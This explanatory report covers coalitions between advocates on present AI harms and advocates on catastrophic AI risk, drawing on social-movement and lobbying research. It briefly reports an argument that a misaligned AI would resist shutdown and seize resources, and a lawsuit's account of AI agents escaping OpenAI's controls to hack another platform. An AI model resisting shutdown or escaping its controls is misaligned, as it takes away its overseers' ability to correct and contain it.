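# When advocates on present AI harms and advocates on catastrophic AI risk form coalitions

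## The two groups of advocates and what counts as a coalition

Two groups of critics press governments to restrain artificial intelligence (AI), for different reasons. Present-harm advocates are people and organizations mainly concerned with damage that AI does now, such as discrimination in hiring, lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children. Catastrophic-risk advocates are those mainly concerned that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Since 2023, members of the two groups have signed declarations together and also attacked each other in public.

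A coalition is a group of separate organizations that pool resources for a shared goal while each keeps its own identity. An event coalition is a temporary alliance for one letter, protest, lawsuit or vote. An enduring coalition lasts across several campaigns, usually with shared meetings, staff or rules.

Most organizations that want AI restrained have a main concern, which is enough to sort them into two groups, though doing so is a simplification. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes many perspectives. *The AI Factions* (2026), a guide to AI politics by Kate Gage, director of the Higher Ground Institute, lists six factions, including a "Tech Right" that opposes most regulation.

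### Catastrophic-risk advocates

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives this group's position in one sentence: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places most of his own work on the safety side, explains the reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that engineers can build a machine far better than people at the skills that matter for taking control, and may do so before long. Unless its makers align its goals closely with human values, the machine may pursue other goals at human expense. Almost any goal would give it reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources, since both would help it reach that goal. Advocates in this group also fear that people will misuse AI, for instance to make biological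 weapons.

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the worry about catastrophic AI risk to the Extropians, a mid-1990s internet mailing list whose members looked forward to radical technological change. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager and became one of the best-known voices warning about AI. Nick Bostrom, also on the list, later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which set out much of the argument. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, posted there too. Some of the people who fear advanced AI and some of the people who build it therefore come from the same small circle, which is one reason some present-harm advocates distrust both.

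Effective altruism is a philosophical movement whose followers use reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good. It dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities. Many followers took jobs in AI safety, including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they believe advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). In a 2024 survey of the movement, 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4, which makes the movement socially quite different from a teachers' union.

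For most of its history, this group worked inside institutions, doing safety research at AI companies, advising governments or writing for think tanks, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts. Street protest came later, with PauseAI and Stop AI, and in 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, some outside company offices. Other organizations on this side include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

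Much of the group's money comes from people close to the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan adds that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. Gage records that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs candidates who favor rules for AI. Some in the group are uncomfortable with these ties. In the guide's September edition, Gage describes a split between MIRI's supporters, who want to shut the whole enterprise down, and those aligned with Coefficient Giving and Anthropic.

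### Two kinds of present-harm advocate

Academic AI ethics researchers are one kind of advocate on present harms. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), their field grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society and gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both date from 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from those conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Terms for racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and "recourse" (a person's ability to challenge an automated decision) appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Terms for catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers, and researchers in each field mostly ignored the other's work.

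The other kind is membership and lobbying groups, most of which began with issues other than AI. They include unions such as the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, child-safety groups such as the Heat Initiative and Fairplay, civil rights groups, and digital rights groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Many of them still work on a long list of other issues. Public Citizen, for example, published *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), about a suit against AI companies, on a website that also carries its campaigns on medicines, trade and money in politics.

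The two kinds have different resources. Unions collect dues and can strike; consumer groups raise donations and go to court; researchers have publications, expert standing and access to the press. Money in the 2026 midterm elections shows the gap plainly. Gage found no political spending at all by the AI ethics camp, while the AFT and the American Association of University Professors helped to pay for Guardrails Alliance, which campaigned against candidates it saw as friendly to the AI industry. (By September, according to Gage, the alliance's largest single donor was an OpenAI employee, who had given $200,000. Funding does not sort neatly either.)

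Research organizations probably treat catastrophic-risk advocates differently than unions or parents' groups do. A researcher's job is largely to describe a problem correctly, so an ally whose description seems wrong to the researcher threatens that work. A union or a parents' group can back a bill for its own reasons without taking a position on its partner's theory of superintelligence. This is a hypothesis, and some organizations don't fit neatly into either group. The AI Now Institute is a research body, yet it signed a "People's Action Plan" against the Trump administration's AI agenda with EPIC and the Writers Guild of America East, according to a news report that the institute reproduces.

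Membership groups are also divided, so any alliance with "the present-harm side" includes only part of it. Building-trades unions want the construction jobs that data centers bring, and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, has not settled on a single position on AI. Child-safety campaigners agree that companies should answer for harm but disagree about the remedy. Gage lists Fairplay and Design It For Us among those who want websites to check users' ages, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future regard such checks as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

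### Why "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are imperfect labels

The two camps are usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety", names that mislead newcomers, even expert ones. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the terms were nearly synonymous until 2022, when he joined OpenAI to work on safety and learned that the two communities "despise each other".

Taken literally, "AI safety" covers both present harms and catastrophic risks. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the plain definition, on which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They argue that many safety researchers would accept it if asked, but in practice treat those topics as marginal and reserve the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause.

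The label "AI safety researcher" is a poor guide to what a person works on. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that only 28, or 1.3%, dealt with catastrophic risk. None named Black communities as people whom AI might harm, and 37% described no harm at all. Most of the field's output concerns model behavior, such as how users can trick models into breaking their rules. The 1.3% figure may understate how many researchers worry about catastrophe, because someone who fears extinction may well write a technical paper that never mentions it.

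In politics, "safety" has an even wider range of meanings. Gage finds that it can mean extinction risk, bias, the protection of children, or, to the industry's defenders, a pretext for rules that favor big companies. "Ethics" is also an ambiguous label, since effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Near-term" and "long-term" have become outdated too. Häggström proposed dropping them in 2024 because many experts by then expected the decisive breakthrough within years.

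The labels "present-harm" and "catastrophic-risk" avoid some of this by naming the main concern, but the boundary between them has become less clear. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against leading AI companies, opens with an event in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's controls and hacked another company's platform. This harm has already happened, and the plaintiffs also use it as evidence that worse will follow.

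### The split from 2016 to 2026

The term "frontier model", which recurs in the policy fights, means one of the most capable AI models of its time. Laws usually define it by the computing power used to train the model and the size of its developer.

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters because the US Congress has not regulated AI, so both groups of advocates have taken their bills to state legislatures.

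- 2016: Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, and colleagues published a paper that shaped AI safety's early technical agenda. Its subject was harmful accidents in real-world systems, a definition that left room for both groups.
- 2018: Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an influential study of bias in commercial facial analysis, and the two ethics conferences began.
- 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Two weeks later the blogger Scott Alexander urged both camps to "get on the same side right away".
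- 2023: After an open letter in March for a pause in AI development and the extinction statement in May, AI ethics researchers objected that talk of doomsday drew attention away from existing harms.
- 2025: In July the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December an executive order set up a task force to sue states over such laws.
- March 2026: Unions, faith groups, conservatives, progressives and catastrophic-risk groups issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
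- September 2026: Heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump administration officials denounced effective altruism. Fight for the Future, known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, told the public to distrust the executives but believe them about the danger (Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026)).
- November 2026: Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported.

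### A scale of cooperation

Some of these episodes bound the participants to each other far more than others did. The episodes can be sorted into four levels of cooperation, from weakest to strongest.

1. Signing the same letter. An organization lends its name and little else. The 2026 declaration put the AFT, SAG-AFTRA and Public Citizen beside ControlAI and PauseAI, and its 34 principles, which Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) summarizes under five themes, gave each signatory something to care about. It did not follow that they agreed on the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

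2. Co-sponsoring a bill. Here organizations formally back one text, lobby for it and defend it through amendments, so they must settle what they want. A joint lawsuit makes similar demands, because the plaintiffs stand behind a single set of claims and ask for a single remedy. Three of the four plaintiffs of November 2026 had signed the declaration in March. That is consistent with a letter leading to something stronger, though they may simply have been willing partners all along.

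3. Sharing staff or money. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which reports more than 50 member organizations, has its own chief executive and executive director and runs joint work on policy and messaging. A co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped to start it. Salaries and work plans outlast a news cycle, and they give members something to lose by leaving.

4. Refusing a deal that would help oneself at the partner's expense. Suppose that Congress offered strong protections for children in exchange for preemption of every state law on frontier models. A child-safety group that turned this down for the sake of its catastrophic-risk partners would pay a real price for the alliance, and so would a catastrophic-risk group that refused the reverse bargain.

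Clear examples of the fourth level are hard to find. When child-safety and civil society groups urged OpenAI in March 2026 to withdraw a California ballot measure on children and AI, they were rejecting what they thought was a bad deal for children, not making a sacrifice for anyone else. EPIC (2026), which joined them, objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

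The rest of this report measures every alliance on this scale, which has two weaknesses. First, reaching a high level does not guarantee the levels below or above it. For example, partners can share an office and still abandon each other over a bill. Second, loyalty at the fourth level shows only when someone offers a tempting deal, so an untested alliance may be stronger or weaker than its record suggests.

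## What research on social movements says about coalition formation

Sociologists have spent decades studying coalitions of unions, environmentalists, peace campaigners, feminists and others. Political scientists have studied interest groups that lobby together. None of the main studies concerns AI, but they yield predictions about present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates, which can be tested against the campaigns of 2023 to 2026.

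In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) review the sociological research and sort the causes of coalitions into five factors: social ties; organizational structure; ideology, culture and identity; the institutional environment; and resources. They discuss the factors separately for clarity but warn that two or more usually act together.

### The five factors

Organizations tend to ally with people they already know. Guenther (2010), whose work Van Dyke and Amos review, found that in one East German town, a women's group with ties to Swedish feminists looked for partners in Sweden after reunification. Activists in another town, who had no such ties, turned to West Germany. Without ties, two groups may not notice that they share an interest. Feminist organizations in Berlin never joined a strike by day care workers, because the organizations were busy with other issues and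 nobody in them argued for the strikers. Groups without ties sometimes form coalitions, but much less often. This pattern predicts that AI ethics and AI safety researchers, who mostly ignore each other's work, will seldom ally unless a broker (a person with working ties in both groups) brings them together.

An organization's structure affects whether it can join a coalition. A group with professional leaders and a clear division of labor can send someone to a partner's meetings and stand by what that person agrees to. This is harder for a group whose members make every decision together. Organizations that work on many issues also join coalitions more readily than those that work on one. The most likely partners among advocates on present harms are therefore groups such as Public Citizen and the American Federation of Teachers, which have paid staff and work on many issues, rather than loose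 networks of academics. Groups on the catastrophic-risk side that campaign only on extinction should find alliances hardest to form.

Similar beliefs make cooperation easier, but similar goals may not be enough. Roth (2010) studied American women's organizations of the early 1970s, many of which failed to ally across racial lines despite broadly similar goals. The obstacle was their members' belief that people should campaign on their own behalf and not on behalf of others. Beliefs about how to campaign could also keep AI advocates apart. An advocate who holds that the people AI harms should lead the response has a reason to avoid a partner funded by the AI industry, even when both support the same bill. Partners may also quarrel over how to describe the problem, which the sociologist Robert Benford called a frame dispute.

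Beliefs can also change. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, at first kept apart because they disagreed about the proper roles of men and women. Suffragists then began to argue that women's special knowledge would be valuable in politics, and the two movements started to work together. Groups that seem incompatible may therefore become allies within a few years if one of them is willing to change its arguments.

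Van Dyke and Amos use "institutional environment" to mean political opportunities, threats and the way a government divides up its work. A hostile politician or employer gives groups a common opponent. Threats also lead donors to give more, as Staggenborg found, so organizations have less reason to compete. The way a government divides its work matters because groups meet where decisions are made. Obach (2010) suggests that American labor and environmental groups cooperate less than they might because the US government treats labor and the environment as separate policy areas, even when a question concerns both. If state legislators send child-safety bills to one committee and frontier-model bills to another, the two groups of AI advocates could work in the same capitol for years and rarely meet. A single federal measure that overrides both kinds of state law would bring them into the same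 fight.

Scarcity gives groups a motive to pool what they have, but running a coalition takes staff time and money, so on balance coalitions are more common when resources are plentiful. Conditions are best when each partner has resources the other lacks. Chung (2001) studied a Los Angeles coalition to which Korean immigrants brought money and African Americans brought organizing skill and contacts. Catastrophic-risk groups with wealthy donors and unions with millions of members could make a similar exchange.

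Inequality between partners, however, can force the weaker one to campaign on the stronger one's issues instead of its own. Bob (2005) documented this among the Ogoni people of the Niger Delta, whose main goals were indigenous rights and autonomy. To win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, they played these goals down and spoke instead about environmental damage and economic exploitation. The alliance did bring them help. A small civil rights group that joins a coalition funded by catastrophic-risk donors could reasonably fear the same pressure to change its subject. This suggests that catastrophic-risk funding will attract some present-harm advocates and put off others.

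### Which combinations of conditions produce a coalition

A list of five factors doesn't show how many of them a coalition needs. In a chapter of *Strategic Alliances* (2010), McCammon and Van Dyke addressed this question by comparing existing studies of coalition formation. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions rather than estimating the separate effect of each.

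In the simplest form of the method, the researcher codes each case for whether each condition was present and whether a coalition formed, then lists every possible combination of conditions in a table. Three conditions give eight combinations, and five give 32. The researcher then picks out the combinations that always go with a coalition and removes any condition that makes no difference. Suppose that coalitions formed wherever groups had congruent ideologies (I) and plentiful resources (R), with a threat (T) or without one (t). Threat makes no difference here, so I·R·T and I·R·t reduce to I·R. Congruent ideologies and plentiful resources are together sufficient, meaning that a coalition formed every time both were present. A necessary condition is one without which no coalition formed.

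According to Van Dyke and Amos, congruent ideology was a critical condition in this comparison. It was sufficient by itself in some cases and often appeared together with plentiful resources. They mention no result of the meta-analysis on threat and base their case for its role on separate studies. One of these, Reger (2002), describes how chapters of the National Organization for Women in Cleveland that had split along class lines reunited after opponents tried to close local abortion clinics.

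If the finding carries over to AI, new grant money will help the two groups form coalitions mainly where they already agree on a lot. A union and a catastrophic-risk group that both object to the power of a few companies have such common ground. An ethics researcher who regards talk of extinction as a distraction has much less in common with an advocate who warns about it.

The result deserves some caution because a researcher who knows that two groups formed a coalition will easily find something congruent in their ideologies, and could probably find as much in groups that never worked together. Coding a condition as present or absent also hides degrees. The beliefs of the two AI groups are neither wholly congruent nor wholly opposed, but a researcher using this method would have to code them as congruent or not.

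### Alliances within one movement and across two

Van Dyke (2003), in *Crossing movement boundaries*, assembled 2,644 left-wing protest events on American college campuses between 1930 and 1990. She used event-history analysis to estimate how the chance of several groups holding a protest together changed with the conditions of the time. Her data also include protests that one group held alone, which provide a comparison that a history of a single coalition lacks.

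The study separates two kinds of joint protest. Two peace groups that march together form a coalition within one movement, whereas a peace group and a women's group form one across movements. The two kinds turned out to have different causes. As ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025) summarizes the results, groups within a movement joined forces in response to local opponents, such as counterdemonstrators or a university's administration. Coalitions across movements formed against more powerful opponents, above all the Reagan administration, which several communities saw as a threat. (ORS Impact, a consultancy, used AI tools to find and summarize the literature and then checked the summaries against the articles.)

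The likely reason is that some threats affect more movements than others. A university president who bans a peace rally gives every peace group on campus a reason to act, but not the Black student union or the gay rights group. A national government can threaten all of them at once, so each has its own reason to join a coalition, and none has to adopt another's cause. Organizations that worked on many issues, such as Students for a Democratic Society, also helped to connect the movements.

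The evidence about hostile administrations is weaker than the number of protests suggests. Only eleven presidents held office between 1930 and 1990, so the finding rests on a handful of administrations, however many protests took place under each. The Reagan years also differed from earlier decades in other ways that might have encouraged joint protest. And students on the same campus can meet far more easily than, say, a parents' group in Ohio and a research institute in Berkeley.

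How the result applies to AI depends on whether the two groups of advocates form one movement or two. If they are one movement, a fairly small opponent, such as a single company that behaves badly or a governor who vetoes a bill, should be enough to unite them. If they are two, they should unite mainly against an opponent strong enough to threaten both, such as the federal government or the AI industry as a whole.

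Advocates on present harms and advocates on catastrophic risk have separate origins, funders and conferences, which suggests at least two movements. There are arguably more, since unions, consumer groups and child-safety campaigners each had their own movement before they took an interest in AI. The joint lawsuit of November 2026 does not settle whether the two groups are one movement, because separate movements might also unite against an opponent as large as five leading AI companies. A better test would be whether one group regularly turns up to help in local disputes that matter only to the other. If it does, the two are behaving as one movement.

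### Why a joint letter needs less agreement than a joint office

Studies differ on how much ideology matters. Many find that differences in belief prevent coalitions, yet Haydu (2012) found that groups with quite different reasons for wanting clean food campaigned together in the late nineteenth century. Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by arguing that partners who attend meetings and plan events together need more ideological agreement than partners in loose alliances.

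Groups that sign a joint letter have to agree only on its text. If they form a coalition with a shared office, they must also agree on which bills to support, whom to hire, what to tell reporters and when to accept a compromise, and any of these decisions may expose a disagreement that the letter didn't raise. Van Dyke and Amos describe a formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands whose members argued over strategy and how to present their case, which made it harder to mobilize protesters.

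ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) similarly distinguishes advocacy coalitions, which are long-term alliances whose members share core beliefs about policy, from "coalitions of convenience". Coalitions of convenience form quickly around a specific threat or opportunity, need less agreement, and usually disband once they achieve their aim, but some become more cohesive and turn into lasting alliances.

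On the four-level scale of cooperation, this implies that the mix of groups will be widest for joint letters, narrower for co-sponsoring a bill, and narrower still for sharing staff.

### Quantitative research since 2017

Most of the newer quantitative work comes from political science and deals with lobbying. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviews 80 journal articles from 1985 to 2023. Sixteen of them tested hypotheses about why an individual group forms or joins a coalition, and the evidence supported 57 of the 77 hypotheses (74%). These are the results for the factors most relevant to AI:

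| Factor | Claim that researchers tested | Hypotheses supported |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Weaker groups are more likely to join coalitions | 11 of 12 |
| Strength | Stronger groups are more likely to join coalitions | 5 of 7 |
| The issue | Groups ally more when an issue is prominent or causes much conflict | 6 of 7 |
| Openness to sharing | Inclusive values or an open personality favor coalitions | 6 of 7 |
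| Third parties | Two groups ally more readily when others are involved | 3 of 3 |
| Similarity | Groups that are politically closer are more likely to ally | 7 of 11 |
| Outside pressure | Groups ally more when they face more competition or outside challenges | 10 of 16 |

Similarity predicts coalitions less well in lobbying than the sociological research suggests it should. This may be because a group that wants votes for a bill gains from having allies legislators don't expect to see together. Pritoni and colleagues note that such "strange bedfellows" form coalitions when circumstances make it useful. That fits the view that loose alliances need less agreement, since groups can back the same bill without sharing much else. For AI, this gives some reason to expect that groups that could not run an organization together will still work together on bills.

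The results on weakness and strength seem to contradict each other. Pritoni and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that groups with moderate resources form most of the coalitions, since groups with very few are unattractive partners and groups with a great deal can lobby alone. If this is right, AI ethics researchers may be absent from some alliances because they have little money or lobbying staff to contribute, rather than because of hostility on either side. The hypothesis also predicts that the best-funded catastrophic-risk groups will sometimes see no need for partners.

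Counting supported hypotheses is a crude way to combine research findings because a small study counts as much as a large one, several hypotheses may come from the same data, and journals may prefer positive results. The perfect score for third parties rests on only three tests. The articles also define "coalition" differently. Of the 80, 59 required some coordinated activity, 12 counted any groups that took the same side, and six required a formal organization. In analyzing why groups join, the reviewers left out studies that counted agreement alone as a coalition. None of the 80 articles used qualitative comparative analysis, McCammon and Van Dyke's method, so the two bodies of research are hard to compare directly.

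Whether like-minded groups stick together also depends on the political system. In *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 551 organizations involved in climate policy in nine countries. Each organization named its long-term partners and gave its position on a range of policy statements. For the ten statements that most divided organizations in each country, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square distance between each organization and its partners on a five-point scale. An organization scores 0 if its partners agree with it completely and 1 if they all stand one point away.

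Across the nine countries, organizations in more majoritarian systems, where the winning side can decide more by itself, worked more with partners who shared their views. The average score was 0.95. Finland, the clearest case of a consensus democracy, where several parties share power and major changes need broad agreement, scored 1.15. South Korea, which is more majoritarian, scored 0.78. Part of the difference between the two countries came from how many partners organizations had, on average 18 in Finland and seven in South Korea. With more partners, it is harder to avoid people who disagree.

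Japan does not fit the pattern, since it counts as a consensus democracy but had the lowest score, 0.77. The effect also weakens when the researchers leave out Finland or South Korea. One person answered for each organization, and in Australia fewer than half of those invited replied. The survey measured existing partnerships, so it cannot show whether shared beliefs led to cooperation or the reverse.

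The United States was not in the sample, and it fits the scheme badly. It has two main parties and winner-take-all elections, like a majoritarian system, but it also divides power between the federal government and the states. The safest prediction is that alliances between present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates should be easier to build in a country like Finland than in the United States. Researchers could test this on European AI policy, although climate policy was fairly consensual in most of the surveyed countries at the time, and AI policy may not be.

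### Formation, survival and success

Researchers have studied how coalitions form far more than whether they last or get what they want. These are separate questions, and a factor that helps with one may do nothing for another. For example, a frightening threat can produce a coalition in a week but leave it with no money, no agreed plan and no reason to continue once the danger passes.

Coalitions can break down when political conditions or resources change. The American antiwar coalition that Heaney and Rojas (2011) studied dissolved after the Democrats won the White House. Many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the problem, and stopped protesting. A coalition of labor and environmental groups in Wisconsin lasted ten years, largely because unions supplied staff and means of communication, and collapsed when this support declined and old differences resurfaced. Feminists for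 Life, a group opposed to abortion, had worked with other feminist organizations on domestic violence and the Equal Rights Amendment. After the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, abortion became central to American feminism, and the group had increasing trouble finding partners.

Van Dyke and Amos conclude that the five factors still matter after a coalition has formed, but that trust and commitment, which grow only as people work together, matter too. This evidence suggests that a coalition of AI advocates that exists to stop one federal measure would be in danger soon after winning. It would also be vulnerable to an issue that its members had been able to ignore. A proposal to halt AI development could become such an issue if it became central to the debate, because some unions want the jobs that data centers bring.

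The evidence on whether coalitions help groups succeed is thin and contradictory. Almeida (2010) compared campaigns against free-market reforms in five Latin American countries and found that activists did better where they formed broad coalitions. Jones and colleagues (2001) compared 14 protest events and found that turnout was higher when one organization led the planning and the others concentrated on bringing people. On lobbying, Pritoni and colleagues cite prominent studies that found groups in coalitions had more influence and others that found they had less.

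Groups choose when to form coalitions, which makes it hard to tell whether coalitions help them win. Coalitions will have a poor record, even if they help, if groups form them mainly when they expect to lose, and will seem more effective than they are if partners join only campaigns that already look promising. Daphi, Anderl and Deitelhoff also observe in *Bridges or divides* that researchers have paid much attention to how coalitions are built and too little to their consequences. We therefore cannot conclude from this research that present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates would win more often together than apart.

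Even the evidence on formation has a serious weakness, because much of the sociological research consists of case studies of coalitions that did form. If every one of those coalitions had a broker, that still wouldn't show that brokers produce coalitions. Brokers may be just as common between groups that never allied, which are rarely studied. Work on failed alliances, such as the Berlin strike, helps, as do Van Dyke's campus data, but such studies are a minority. Historians of AI advocacy could make the same mistake by concentrating on the joint letters that were published and overlooking drafts that nobody signed.

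The research also leans toward left-wing coalitions. Van Dyke and Amos found surprisingly few studies of right-wing ones, and they say nobody has established whether the same factors explain them. The 2,644 protests Van Dyke studied were all left-wing. But conservatives and faith groups signed the March 2026 declaration alongside unions and progressives, and these studies offer little guidance on how such an alliance forms or holds together.

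## Disputes over how to describe the problem

Some disagreements between coalition partners do more damage than others. Sociologists tell them apart using the idea of a frame, which is an account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what people should do about it.

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides framing into three tasks. Activists identify a problem and its cause (diagnosis), propose a remedy and a plan for achieving it (prognosis), and give people a reason to act (motivation). A child-safety campaigner might argue that companies design chatbots to keep teenagers talking, that parents should be able to sue those companies, and that angry parents can get a legislature to act. A catastrophic-risk advocate might argue that companies are racing to build machines nobody can control, that governments should stop them, and that little time remains.

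Groups that fear the same thing may blame different causes. American peace groups of the 1980s all wanted to prevent nuclear war, but Benford and Snow list at least seven explanations these groups gave for the danger, including moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism and one or both superpowers. The cause a group blames tends to narrow the remedies it considers reasonable. Someone who blames the defense industry, for example, will expect little from a treaty that leaves the industry alone.

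Warning of a huge danger makes it hard to motivate people. Disarmament activists gave four kinds of reasons to join them: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and taking part was a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less able they felt to change anything, and they compensated by appealing to duty. Advocates who warn of extinction from AI probably face the same difficulty.

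### Quarrels among peace groups in Austin

In *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), Benford applied the sociologist Erving Goffman's term "frame dispute" to quarrels inside a movement, drawing on fieldwork in Austin, Texas. The groups there shared an aim and had good reason to cooperate, yet he found disputes throughout the movement, which he sorted into three kinds.

- **Disputes over diagnosis** concern what is wrong. Some Austin groups wanted to concentrate on underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, while others preferred to go after particular policies and politicians, according to *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements.
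- **Disputes over the remedy** concern what to do. The American movement against the death penalty has a lasting one, between activists who want to abolish the punishment and lawyers who try to save one client at a time.
- **Disputes over presentation**, which Benford called frame resonance disputes, concern how to win the most support. People in such a dispute may agree on both the problem and the remedy.

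Organizers of a California ballot measure from the same period first called for a freeze on nuclear weapons and for moving the savings to human needs. When polls predicted defeat, they cut the part about human needs, and voters passed the rest. The cut may not have won the vote, since opinion could have shifted for other reasons. But AI advocates may face a similar tradeoff if they add worker protections to a bill on frontier models, which could gain them a union's support and lose them some voters.

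The Austin disputes were between radicals and moderates. *Gramsci and Goffman, together at last* (Hardnack, 2019) describes such disputes as contests for leadership, in which each faction tries to win over other activists. This would explain why people who want similar things can argue so bitterly, since they are competing for largely the same audience.

Benford concluded that disputes both hurt and helped the movement he studied, according to a later summary by him and Snow. The disputes affected how the movement was organized, how its groups dealt with each other and how members saw themselves. Hardnack, however, takes Benford to have found that disputes undermine movements. One possible benefit is a division of labor. The two wings of the anti-death-penalty movement never settled their disagreement, but they still work together because each recognizes that it needs the other.

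Benford studied one city and one movement, so the balance of harm and benefit may differ elsewhere. The Austin groups also saw themselves as parts of the same movement, which gave them a reason to reconcile. AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers mostly have no such tie, and a researcher who breaks with the other camp may lose nothing.

### The pause letter and the reply to it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and a great deal of press coverage, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023).

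The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied to the letter within days. Their 2021 paper had described large language models as systems that string words together without understanding them, and had warned about bias and environmental costs. In the reply, they argued that AI was already doing harm, and that the harm followed from choices made by people and companies. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability and an end to the exploitation of workers. That July, Bender put the objection more sharply, writing that elites are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet ..." (quoted by Bristow and colleagues).

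The letter and its critics disagreed most about what AI companies were doing wrong. The letter mainly warned that labs were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or control. Its critics were worried about companies that exploited workers, took data and flooded the internet with synthetic media. Both accused AI companies of recklessness, so they partly agreed on whom to blame.

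The letter's supporters and its critics were closer on the remedy, where they disagreed mainly about what should come first. A government could adopt both a six-month pause in training and a rule requiring companies to disclose their training data. The pause would not help someone whom an existing system had wrongly turned down for a job, and the disclosure rule would not make a future system controllable. The critics also endorsed some of the letter's other proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media.

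The critics, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots," also complained that the letter was full of hype. This was another disagreement about diagnosis, rather than about how to present a shared view of the world. They thought the letter's view was wrong, so more careful wording would not have satisfied them.

The quarrel is also hard to reconcile with a claim in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which cites broad support for the 2023 pause letter as evidence that the two research communities share a critique of unrestrained AI. A long list of signatures doesn't show that both communities supported the letter. The paper does summarize their difference neatly: safety researchers treat making AI serve human purposes as a problem of control, and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

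### What each side holds against the other

Bristow and colleagues mapped the complaints that the two research camps make about each other. They stress that they are describing stereotypes that many individuals don't fit, and that the "two camps" overlap and disagree internally.

In this account, ethics researchers object first to the evidence, accusing advocates on catastrophic risk of exaggerating what AI can do, assigning probabilities to catastrophes without data, drawing poor analogies with nuclear weapons and failing to explain how AI would kill everyone. They also distrust a group made up largely of highly educated, affluent, secular white men who claim to speak for all humanity. Some trace the whole concern to a set of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they link to eugenics.

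Ethics researchers also complain about how they have been treated. Safety advocates have called their concerns "pet issues", and some researchers suffered professionally for raising them, often at companies that now advertise their commitment to safety. Many also believe that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms. They point out that such talk is useful to AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and helps their executives dominate discussions of regulation.

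The safety camp replies that its critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without giving good arguments. It objects to insults such as "fearmongering" and "pseudo-religious", and to critics who called language models "spicy autocorrect" without considering whether they could become the basis of autonomous agents. Safety researchers think it is unfair to accuse them of sharing a corrupt ideology, because the accusation lumps together distinct ideas and because a danger may be real whoever first pointed it out. Some feel that colleagues have punished them for raising a serious concern in good faith. They also worry that repairing today's algorithms will achieve little if a looming catastrophe is ignored. *Mind the Gap!* adds the practical complaint that ethics researchers often criticize whole social systems in ways engineers find hard to turn into changes to a model.

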